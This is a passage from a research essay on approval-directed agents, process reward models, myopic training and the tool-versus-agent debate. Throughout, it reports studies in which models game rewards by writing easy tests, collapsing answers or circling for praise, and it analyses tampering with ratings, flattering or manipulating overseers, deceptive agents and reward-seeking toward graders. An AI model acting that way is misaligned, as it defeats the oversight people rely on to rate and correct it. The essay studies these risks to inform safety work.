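Even their instructions for judging steps required people to look ahead. They had to mark the first step that stated something incorrect, or after which it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step". Applying the second criterion means considering how the solution could continue.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared reward models trained on judgments of steps with reward models trained on outcomes. The models trained on steps were better throughout the tested range of 1 to 200 solutions per problem. A large reward model judged the steps, rather than people. Lightman and colleagues warn that such tests may understate how well checking final answers works, because their problems made it unusually easy to reach a right answer through wrong steps. Their best step-scoring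 model reached 78.2 percent accuracy on a set of competition problems, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025).

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* announced this work and stressed that the method did better even when judged by outcomes. This partially answers Byrnes, because supervising the process improved performance instead of reducing it. But a person can check a line of algebra without knowing the history of a whole project, while Byrnes thought auditors couldn't check an airplane design without that knowledge.

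Human labels are expensive, so researchers soon began to generate them automatically by having a model finish each solution several times, as in the egg example. As a result, many process reward models learned to predict whether a solution would end in a correct answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) argued that they should predict outcomes. They scored each step by how much it changed the chance of a correct answer, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage. A model other than the one being trained finished the solutions. If that model solved the egg problem from scratch in half of its attempts, the wrong division would earn 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the right one only 0.125. Using these scores to guide a search for solutions gave more than 8 percent higher accuracy than using outcome reward models, and made the search 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

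In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) then compared reward models trained on labels from automatic completion, labels from a language model that judged each step, and the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. In one test, the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and the researchers checked the final answer. In the other, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. The score on this second test is a kind of average that is high only if the model does well both on solutions with errors and on solutions without them.

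| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers when picking from eight (%) | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic completion | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. In the first test, the differences are tiny, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2 percent, better than any of the three. In the second, the differences are large, even though there were fewer human labels than labels of any other kind. Forecasts of success therefore seem a poor substitute for judgments of correctness, even if they are about as useful for picking answers.

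Zhang and colleagues confirmed the difference using solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. A model trained on a public set of automatically completed solutions found the error in 3.8 percent of these on average, compared with 38.2 percent for the model trained on human labels. A model of about the same size reached 53.9 percent when they kept only the training examples where automatic completion and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was.

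They also found that four existing process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so those models behaved much like judges of outcomes.

Later work has taken both approaches. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct labels that are too high because a model later noticed its own mistake, or too low because the model failed after a good step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines an error as a conclusion that is false or doesn't follow logically, but trains its error-finding model on whether whole solutions succeeded. *LeanPRM* (2026) avoids outcomes more completely by taking its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It uses these labels to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

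A proof checker can verify that a step is valid, but many valid steps are useless. Somebody working on the egg problem could write "100 = 100" on every line and never make a mistake. An approval-directed agent that chose steps only for their correctness would have no reason to do the division instead. To get a solution, the overseer has to rate useful steps above pointless ones, and a step's usefulness depends on what it leads to.

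Outside mathematics, it is often unclear what a correct step would be. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that this is true of single actions by AI agents, so designers have to estimate their correctness from eventual outcomes. In the paper's own method, a program checks that each operation handles the right kind of data. On the server, such a check could confirm that the delete command names a real folder, but the command would pass even on the day before an audit.

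### Rules adopted for their results

Suppose the administrators lose some important files and adopt a rule that nobody may delete backups in the 30 days before an audit. Whoever wrote the rule connected audits with old files, but an overseer who applies it only has to check the date, and so does a predictor. A learned shortcut that links audits with low ratings would predict this overseer's ratings perfectly, because the overseer uses the same shortcut. If a colleague needs the backups for a restore tomorrow, deleting them could do just as much harm, but this overseer's rating wouldn't change.

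Cushman's account of how people come to value actions has a similar structure. The brain associates an action with the rewards and punishments that have followed it, without recording what made the action good or bad. Past results shape the judgment, but the person doesn't have to imagine future ones. People seem to rely more on this kind of learning when learning to avoid harming others than when protecting themselves (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*), so it may be common among overseers who worry about an agent harming other people.

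The outcomes of past decisions can also change how much people rely on moral rules. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave participants 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one choice and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favored the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before making the next. Breaking the rule for the greater good always turned out well in one group and badly in the other.

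In the first experiment, the share of participants choosing the option with the better balance of costs and benefits rose from 51.8 percent on the first dilemma to 68.2 percent on the last in the group where that choice worked out well, and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 percent in the group where it didn't. The dilemmas involved different actions, and the researchers' modeling suggests that many participants had learned which way of deciding to trust. In later experiments, the effect carried over to decisions about donating real money. Participants were making their own choices, so the study is only indirect evidence of how they would rate an agent's choices.

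To predict such an overseer's approval, an agent needs to know how the rules have worked out so far, which depends more on remembering past outcomes than on forecasting new ones. Predicting reflective approval does require forecasting, because an overseer with several days to think may ask whether a rule still serves its purpose. For example, someone who adopted the audit rule to protect files that people will need could decide, on reflection, that it should also cover restores. To predict that decision, the agent has to recognize that a restore may need the backups.

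An overseer also has to forecast outcomes when a rule refers to the future, such as a ban on deleting files that anybody will need, when two rules conflict, and when no rule applies. If one rule requires keeping the server running and another requires keeping the backups, the overseer will probably consider which would be worse to break. When no rule applies, an overseer could avoid forecasting by disapproving of anything the rules don't expressly allow. The agent would then have to ask first whenever something new came up, even if the disk filled up overnight when nobody was awake to answer.

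## Does choosing the most approved action amount to choosing by consequences?

If an overseer's ratings perfectly reflect the long-run results of every action, an agent that takes the highest-rated action behaves exactly like one that works out those results and takes the action with the best ones. The two agents can behave differently when the ratings reflect something else, or when the first agent also gives weight to the ratings it will get later.

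### When the two agents act alike

Suppose an agent receives a reward at each step for how good that step's results are. The optimal action-value, written Q\*(*s*, *a*), is the action-value of *a* if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

> Q\*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ × max Q\*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is this step's reward, γ is the discount factor, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over every action *a*′ available in *s*′.

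An agent that maximizes long-run reward takes the action with the highest Q\*(*s*, *a*). An approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest App(*s*, *a*). If the overseer rates every action so that App(*s*, *a*) = Q\*(*s*, *a*), both agents choose the same action unless there is a tie. This holds in every situation, so the two agents behave identically.

Suppose an agent looks after a server for two days and has three options today. Tomorrow's reward depends only on today's choice and counts as much as today's reward.

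| Action today | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Optimal action-value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Install an update | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Replace the disk | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that maximized only today's reward would restart the server. An agent that maximized the total reward over both days would install the update, and so would an approval-directed agent whose overseer rates the three actions 4, 5 and 4. The approval-directed agent doesn't have to add up the rewards itself, because the overseer has already included tomorrow's 2 points in the rating.

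The agents match exactly only if the overseer forecasts correctly. If the overseer doesn't know about the tax audit, an agent that predicts the ratings perfectly still chooses by consequences, but by the ones the overseer expects.

The overseer also has to assume that the agent will act well afterwards. Suppose the update helps only if the agent configures it properly tomorrow, and the agent usually doesn't. An overseer who expects the usual mistake might rate the update below a restart. An agent that always follows such ratings does at least as well as it usually would, but it can miss the best plan. Revising the ratings as the agent improves can gradually lead it to better plans. MacGlashan and colleagues show that a learner trained on feedback of this kind settles on behavior that no small change would improve. They add that a trainer can't know the learner's usual behavior exactly without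 looking inside it, and in practice has to estimate it by watching.

Small errors in the ratings don't matter if the best action still gets the highest rating. In the table, the update is rated a full point above the next action, so errors of less than half a point can't change the choice. An overseer could even report only the order of the actions, if the agent knew that order for certain. An uncertain agent has to average the possible ratings, so the gaps between them matter, as they did when Arthur considered crossing the bridge.

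It is always possible to construct a reward that fits an overseer's ratings, even if the overseer rates actions by rules instead of results and there may be no reward for good results behind the ratings. Subtracting the top rating in each situation from all the ratings there makes the highest reward in every situation exactly 0. Knox and colleagues prove that with such a reward, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best long-run plan. No plan can total more than 0, and this one always reaches 0.

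Every approval-directed agent maximizes the long-run total of some reward. For the overseer who forbids deleting backups without written permission, that total might measure how well the agent has followed the rule. Conversely, *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. We therefore can't tell from behavior alone which description is right. This equivalence is a serious objection to approval-direction only when the reward behind the ratings measures results in the world, as it does for an overseer who rates actions by the results they expect.

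### Ngo's case against myopic training

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew a practical conclusion from the equivalence. Myopic training teaches an agent to maximize only the feedback on its current action, and some researchers hoped it would produce agents that don't plan far ahead.

Ngo asked what feedback designers should give if they knew the ideal reward. In myopic training, the best feedback would be the optimal action-value. In ordinary training, the agent receives the reward itself, but it also does well by estimating the optimal action-value. That estimate probably requires reasoning about long-term consequences in both cases, so Ngo saw no strong reason to expect myopic training to produce myopic thinking. Myopic training also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to judge what an action will lead to instead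 of scoring results as they arrive.

He wasn't persuaded that myopic training would prevent tampering either. An agent is unlikely to take control of its own feedback by accident, he argued, because doing so is difficult. Designers therefore need to keep it from intending to, and he didn't expect myopic training to help much with that. He also thought the agent might still manipulate its overseer, who has to consider the agent's future outputs to rate its present ones.

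Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but still considered the training useful. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan earn the most reward in the long run, since an agent can often collect more of a badly chosen reward by gaining resources and preventing interference. Shah thought a small mistake in approval was much less likely to favor a catastrophe.

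If a designer rewards the server agent for free disk space, the best long-run plan may be to delete everything and lock out anyone who might add files. If an overseer instead rates deletion a few points too high, the agent may delete some backups it should have kept. It would lock people out only if the overseer rated doing so above every alternative. Ngo's equivalence doesn't address this point, because it compares the two kinds of training when the feedback is ideal, while Shah compared them when it is slightly wrong. However, Shah's reply assumes an accurate predictor, so it doesn't address Ryan Carey's warning about errors on unfamiliar actions.

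Evan Hubinger, who studies how training can produce deceptive systems, focuses on how an agent thinks. *Open Problems with Myopia*, which he wrote with Mark Xu, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and notes that the training doesn't guarantee the cognition. Xu and Hubinger want myopic cognition because an agent that deceives its trainers gives up reward now to get more later, which a truly myopic agent shouldn't do. They admit that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

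Hubinger has also suggested that a safe objective should depend directly on the agent's output, not on the output's consequences. An overseer who only checks for written permission could supply ratings that meet this standard. Ratings equal to the optimal action-value would make an approval-directed agent most useful, but they fail the standard because they depend on the consequences of its actions.

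### What happens when an agent adds up its ratings

The two ways of using approval part when an action affects later ratings. Suppose the overseer rates action X at 3 and action Y at 6. X would raise every later rating by 5, while Y would change nothing later. A myopic agent takes Y. An agent that adds up its ratings over *n* later steps compares:

> X: 3 + 5*n*  Y: 6

It prefers X once one later rating counts, because X's total is then 3 + 5 = 8. If later ratings are discounted by a factor γ, X wins when γ is above 0.6 with one later rating, or above 0.375 with an endless series of them. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that designers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward.

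Action X might be flattery that makes the overseer more generous, or a change to the software that records the ratings. It might also be useful maintenance that makes later work go better. But an overseer who rates long-run results has already included the benefits of that maintenance in the rating of 3, so an agent that adds the later ratings of 5 counts those benefits twice.

Double counting can lead an agent to choose a worse action even without any manipulation. In the table of server actions, the update has a value of 5 today and leads to a value of 2 tomorrow, for a sum of 7. Replacing the disk has a value of 4 today and leads to another 4 tomorrow, for a sum of 8. An agent that adds up action-values therefore replaces the disk, although the update produces more reward.

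Ratings that measure an action's advantage over the best available action don't have this problem. The update scores 0 today and replacing the disk scores −1, while tomorrow's best action scores 0 either way. X scores −3 and Y scores 0, and no later score can make up for X's −3, because the best action in every later situation scores 0. But to calculate these scores, a designer has to find the top rating in each situation, which is hard when the possible actions are all the replies a chatbot could write.

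Knox and Stone tested what happens when agents add up real people's ratings. They used feedback from 19 people who had each taught an agent to drive a simulated car out of a valley by rocking back and forth to build speed. They built a model to predict each person's ratings, then trained new agents to maximize the predicted ratings with different discount factors.

Agents that looked only at the present rating (γ = 0) generally did well. When γ was 0.99, 18 of the 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and when it was 1, all 19 did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. All five of the failed agents that Knox and Stone watched went around in circles. People generally praise more than they punish, as 45 of 46 trainers had done in two earlier experiments, so an agent can often collect more praise by never finishing.

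The 19 trainers had taught myopic agents, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore set the discount factor, γ, before new trainers taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid. Performance again fell as γ rose, and trainers of far-sighted robots punished them more.

But the problem largely disappeared when reaching the goal returned the robot to the start instead of ending the task. Robots then learned well with γ at 0.99, and there was some evidence that they learned where the goal was and not just which steps to take. A robot that has learned where the goal is can find another route if somebody blocks the usual one. A myopic robot needs its trainer to judge the new steps, which Knox and Stone describe as forcing the trainer to micromanage.

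### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A reward model trained on people's comparisons of video clips may learn something close to the advantage. Designers often use its scores as rewards and train an agent to maximize their sum. Knox and colleagues' theorem shows that this mistake would be harmless if the learned advantage were exact, since the best action would always score 0.

Scores learned from comparisons can all be off by the same constant, because the comparisons barely constrain it. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the score of every step raises both totals equally. The model then predicts the same choices, so the constant can't be determined from the training data. This error doesn't affect an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, but it can lead an agent that adds up scores across steps to choose badly.

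Suppose a wasted step should score −1, but every learned score is 1.2 too high. The wasted step scores 0.2, so an agent can keep gaining points by walking in circles. If the scores are too low instead, even good steps lose points, and the agent has a reason to end the task early.

Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in small grid worlds, comparing agents that took the highest-scoring action with agents that added up the same scores. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the total score of the best available loop correctly predicted which would do better. Agents that summed the learned scores even learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. Mistakenly summing the scores is therefore often harmless, but a designer can't easily tell in advance when it will cause problems. Including clips that continue after a task has ended,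 with no further reward, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

Their argument also explains a puzzling feature of chatbot training. Developers usually train a chatbot on each reply's score separately, although its replies affect the rest of the conversation. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages, because each score then already reflects the reply's effect on later turns.

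### Adding up ratings of reasoning steps

Similar failures occur when designers train language models on ratings of individual steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems using a process reward model trained on human judgments of correctness. Training quickly collapsed when the scores of all the steps were added up. Preliminary thinking scored high, while attempts at the solution could score low, so the models learned to write only the thinking.

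Cheng and colleagues then scored each solution by its worst step. Under this rule, a model can't gain by adding more highly rated steps, because an extra step can't raise the lowest score. Training became much more stable, and it took about 30 percent as many training steps to match the results of using checked final answers. Cheng and colleagues also describe models that still gamed the rule by shrinking their answers to a single step or to nothing. Their best model used the step scores plus checked answers for a tenth of its problems.

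A video-editing agent failed in much the same way in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026). Its training combined a rating for each turn with a score for the finished task. After the 30th update, the turn ratings kept rising while the task scores fell. The agent went on calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. When the researchers reduced the weight on turn ratings to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agent did about as well as one trained on task scores alone, averaging 0.568 against 0.559 across three types of task.

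In both cases the ratings were useful for judging single steps but misleading when added up. But neither training method was approval-directed, and the raters weren't trying to estimate each step's full long-run value. A rater estimating that value would have given a low score to another round of evidence once the agent had enough to finish.

Farquhar and colleagues compared myopic and ordinary training more directly in the MONA experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training rewarded the whole sequence, and the model learned to write tests that its programs could easily pass. Under MONA, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the model didn't learn the trick. In this task, the loan applications and a simulated world where an agent could block a camera, MONA prevented multi-step tricks even when the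 overseer couldn't detect them. It doesn't protect against tricks that pay off within a single step.

### Myopic training can fail to produce a myopic agent

Setting γ to 0 should make an agent take Y instead of X, but it doesn't always work. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test with the same structure. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so a myopic agent should always defect.

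Simple myopic learners nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still myopic, but those that cooperated tended to have higher scores at selection, so cooperation spread.

Another method, Q-learning, failed without any such selection. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time, even though γ was 0. The agent couldn't see its previous move and usually repeated it, so its estimates came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look at least as good, although defecting always adds half a point to the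 present round.

An approval predictor could make the same error. Suppose flattery makes an overseer more generous the next day, and an agent that flatters today usually flattered yesterday too. The training data will then show high ratings on days when the agent flatters. If the predictor's inputs don't include yesterday's behavior, it may attribute those ratings to today's flattery, and a perfectly myopic agent would then choose to flatter.

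Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by regularly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a simulated news service, where selection had led recommendation systems to change their users' interests faster.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes stranger ways a myopic agent might act as if the future mattered. In one example, pressing a button gives the agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the next episode. If the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does, it may refuse to press, because a predecessor that also refused would not have taken 10 points from it. The agent may also refuse if the button instead takes 10 points from every episode after the 1,000th and it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is already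 in one of those episodes. Xu and Hubinger present these as problems for very capable agents, and the reasons to worry about them are so far theoretical.

### Tampering with the present rating

Being myopic doesn't protect against an action that raises its own rating. Suppose an honest action deserves a 4, and a tampering action deserves a 1 but adds 5 to whatever rating the overseer gives next. If the overseer rates each action after the agent takes it, the tampering action gets a 6 and the honest one gets a 4, so a myopic agent trained on those ratings learns to tamper.

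In the decoupled approval method of Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, the agent takes one action at each step and asks the overseer to rate another, which it has selected independently. If the agent has acted honestly, the overseer might rate tampering 1 and honesty 4. If it has just tampered, both ratings rise by 5, to 6 and 9. Honesty stays 3 points ahead in both cases because tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. The method can fail if tampering favors particular answers, for example by adding 5 only when the agent asks about tampering.

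The question itself can also influence the overseer. A manipulative agent can change the rating through the same information the overseer needs to forecast consequences well. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. Reading the propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve, but an overseer who doesn't read it will find it harder to predict how the novel would affect other readers. If overseers reject whatever they can't assess safely, the agent can take only actions with simple, immediate benefits.

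### Whose side a trained model takes

Developers often train language models on a grader's scores without giving them an explicit rule to maximize approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether this training makes a model favor what its grader wants. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

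The result is good evidence that training on scores can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about who is scoring it. Such a model has in effect learned to predict approval, even though nobody built an approval predictor into it. It may also act on the wrong overseer's approval, since the grader in training can reward something different from what the model's later users want. But the experiment covers only one model family and one training run. It also doesn't show whether the model would choose X or Y, because a model could give the answer its grader prefers now and still ignore every later score.

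*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation for the trend. In principle, a model could earn high rewards by memorizing a good action for every training task, without reasoning about reward. The essay uses a simplified mathematical model to compare learning separate skills for each task with learning to reason about what earns reward. As the training tasks become more varied, training becomes more likely to favor reasoning about reward, provided this reasoning helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that a model that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at a task directly. If the prediction holds, the varied training that makes an assistant broadly useful would also make it more likely to reason about what its grader will reward.

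## Is forecasting consequences different in kind from selecting actions by them?

A forecast and a choice can rest on the same expectations about the future, but they go wrong in different ways. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. But if the detective recorded the margarine as butter, he could fix his mistake by changing the record.

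An approval predictor resembles the detective's record, except that it describes a rating nobody has given yet. If it predicts 7.8 for deleting the old backups and the overseer's rating is −1, the designers correct the prediction. By contrast, the rule that selects the action with the highest predicted rating changes the world through that action.

### Two views of the same agent

One argument for a difference in kind is that a predictor can be equally accurate whether the outcome it forecasts is good or bad. Correctly returning −45 for deleting backups before a restore is as accurate as correctly returning 7.8 for deleting them on an ordinary day. The same forecasts can also lead to opposite choices. Suppose the predictor returns 7.8 for deleting the backups, 6 for compressing the logs and 4 for asking first. A system that picks the highest score deletes the backups, one that picks the lowest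 asks first, and a third might print the list and stop. All three use the same predictor, so the selection must happen outside it.

If that is right, an agent could contain a detailed model of outcomes without the motives that make goal-directed agents worrying. For example, a predictor might forecast that somebody will switch the agent off tomorrow, but making that forecast would not give the predictor a reason to prevent the shutdown.

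The case against a difference in kind considers the agent as a whole. Selecting by consequences means choosing an action because its forecast outcome ranks highest on some measure. Suppose the overseer's estimate that somebody will need the backups rises from 2 to 10 percent, nothing else changes, and the agent stops deleting them. Its earlier deletions were then also due to a forecast. Although the selection rule contains no information about backups and the predictor doesn't act on files, together they pick the action whose expected results the overseer likes best.

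A goal-directed agent can also be divided into a forecaster and a rule for choosing actions, and its forecaster, like an approval predictor, does not favor predictions of good outcomes. If this division showed that an agent didn't select actions by their consequences, then no goal-directed agent would select actions by their consequences either.

This argument settles the question for the whole agent, at least when the overseer rates actions by their expected results, but it does not refute the point about the predictor.

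### The argument over tool AI

Researchers had a similar dispute before Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one of Karnofsky's (2012) criticisms was that the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. He described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user, including the action's probable results.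 He thought it was a category error to describe such a tool as wanting anything, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive people.

By this standard, Arthur is an agent, since he carries out the action with the highest predicted approval. But the distinction doesn't separate forecasting from selecting, because Karnofsky's tool also selects. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, Karnofsky wrote the tool as a short program that predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, then selects the action with the highest score. It differs from an agent only in that it doesn't carry out that action.

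Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, suggest what to collect and explain why. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore the institute's safety theories too.

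Yudkowsky disputed that the tool's last step, showing the user a plan, is safe, because it affects what the user does. If a user asks a chess program why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so the program has to choose what to show. The designer therefore needs some measure of a good explanation, and Yudkowsky thought the obvious ones would go wrong. If the measure is how accurate the user's beliefs end up, a pessimistic report can score well by causing the outcome it predicts. If the measure is how well things turn out, the program may give the user false information that leads them to do the right thing.

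He had also argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what information to gather and which of many possible calculations to run. Karnofsky found this vague, and pointed out that ordinary software performs powerful calculations without becoming an agent. A forecaster with limited computing time does have to select its calculations by what they will achieve, but that doesn't imply it will select events outside the computer in the same way.

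The two men also disagreed about how well people could check a capable tool. Karnofsky thought developers could build interfaces that made its reasoning understandable, as they do for other software. Yudkowsky gave the example of the program that won a competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, so he thought any particular prediction would be hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected the program's developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did.

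In Karnofsky's design, a person reads the plan before anyone acts on it, and this review is the safeguard. Arthur instead relies on a prediction of what that person would think, so his safeguard is only as reliable as the prediction.

### Knowing about an outcome and controlling it

Later researchers tried to make the distinction exact. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw an agent's situation as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the agent's decision and its score. Something has value of information if the agent could score higher by finding it out before deciding. It has value of control if the agent could score higher by setting it. An instrumental control incentive requires more. The agent's decision has to be able to affect the thing, and that effect has to matter to the score, so that the arrows run:

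> decision → outcome → score

The tax audit shows that one of these can be present without another. As before, suppose one full disk in ten comes just before an audit, when deletion is worth −1. An agent that is scored on actual results and can't see the calendar does best by always deleting the backups, and averages 6.92. If it can see the calendar, it compresses the logs before audits and averages 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62, so the audit has value of information. An agent that could cancel audits would average 7.8, so the audit also has value of control. But none of the agent's three commands affects the audit, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

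Losing files that somebody needs is different, because deletion causes it. Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for things the decision can't affect, since an agent can't look up the result of a choice before making it. The agent has to predict the loss from other information, such as the audit.

If the agent's score is the rating the overseer gives after seeing the results, the arrows run from the command to the lost files and then to the score. The agent then has an incentive to control whether anybody loses files, and also to control the overseer's mood if its commands can affect it. But Arthur's score is a prediction that the predictor makes from the situation and the proposed command before anything happens, so no later event can change it. In this diagram, Arthur has an incentive to find out about the audit but not to control what happens to the files.

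Everitt and colleagues recommend nearly the same arrangement for a system that chooses which posts to show people online. Rewarding the system for the number of clicks gives it an incentive to change users' opinions, perhaps because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of each user's original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing a user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effects of earlier posts.

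### Foreseeing an outcome and intending it

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask which outcomes are an agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect, even though he forecast it correctly.

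The same test works on the server. Suppose a harmless deletion is worth 10, compressing the logs is worth 6, and the difference comes entirely from the extra disk space that deletion frees. A goal-directed agent deletes the backups, for an expected 7.8. If compressing were guaranteed to free just as much space, it would be worth 10, which is at least as good as deleting the backups, so the agent intends to free the extra space. If compressing were guaranteed to destroy the backups too, it would be worth 6 − 0.02 × 110 = 3.8, which is worse than 7.8. The agent therefore doesn't intend to destroy the backups, even though it knows it is destroying them.

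An agent can also act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. In that case, Ward and colleagues suppose that a set of outcomes is guaranteed together, leaving out any that make no difference. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the score through that outcome, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. When the score is a predicted rating, Arthur intends to take a command with a high predicted rating, and freeing disk space is a side effect.

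They also give a version of the test for an observer who can't see the agent's score. The observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent behaves differently. For example, a new compression program might free as much space as deletion does. If the overseer has heard about it, they rate compressing the logs 10. A predictor that has also heard about it predicts 10, and Arthur compresses the logs. By this version of the test, he had been deleting files to free space. But if the overseer hasn't heard about the program, an agent that predicts immediate approval keeps deleting files even if it knows about the program, so it appears not to have been deleting them to free space.

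Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of the test agree for a system that always maximizes the same measure and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Arthur's predicted ratings can change when the consequences of an action change, so the proof doesn't cover him. He can fail the test based on his score and pass the one based on his behavior.

The behavioral version can misidentify a model's intentions. When the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, it told them to seek emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on the way, it answered the question about aspirin. They concluded that it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. But GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model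 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. The added sentence probably changed more than the user's apparent knowledge, for instance by making the request look suspicious. A note about a new compression program could mislead an observer in the same way if it also made the overseer more worried about deletion.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90 percent probability, so going right finds it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If somebody instead puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, going right succeeds only 30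 percent of the time, and a mouse that learns of the change goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this criterion, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe got wider.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on what we include in the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which would change their behavior only after retraining.

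If Arthur relies on a lookup table and his training has ended, he fails this test when the new compression program is introduced, because he keeps returning the old ratings. If his predictor can read and interpret the announcement, he passes without more training. If training on hindsight ratings continues, even the lookup table passes, because better results lead to higher ratings, which become new entries in the table. But if the overseer checks only for written permission, neither reading the announcement nor retraining makes Arthur respond to the extra space.

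Kenton and colleagues use their test to dispute the earlier conclusion about predicted clicks. Designers commonly train a model of users on past clicks. If posts began to influence people differently, the clicks would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues treat this adaptation as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. The original diagram showed that the score was a prediction but not where the prediction came from. They think the people who drew it probably had a different source for the model in mind. Tom Everitt co-wrote all three papers, so this is partly a correction of his own earlier work.

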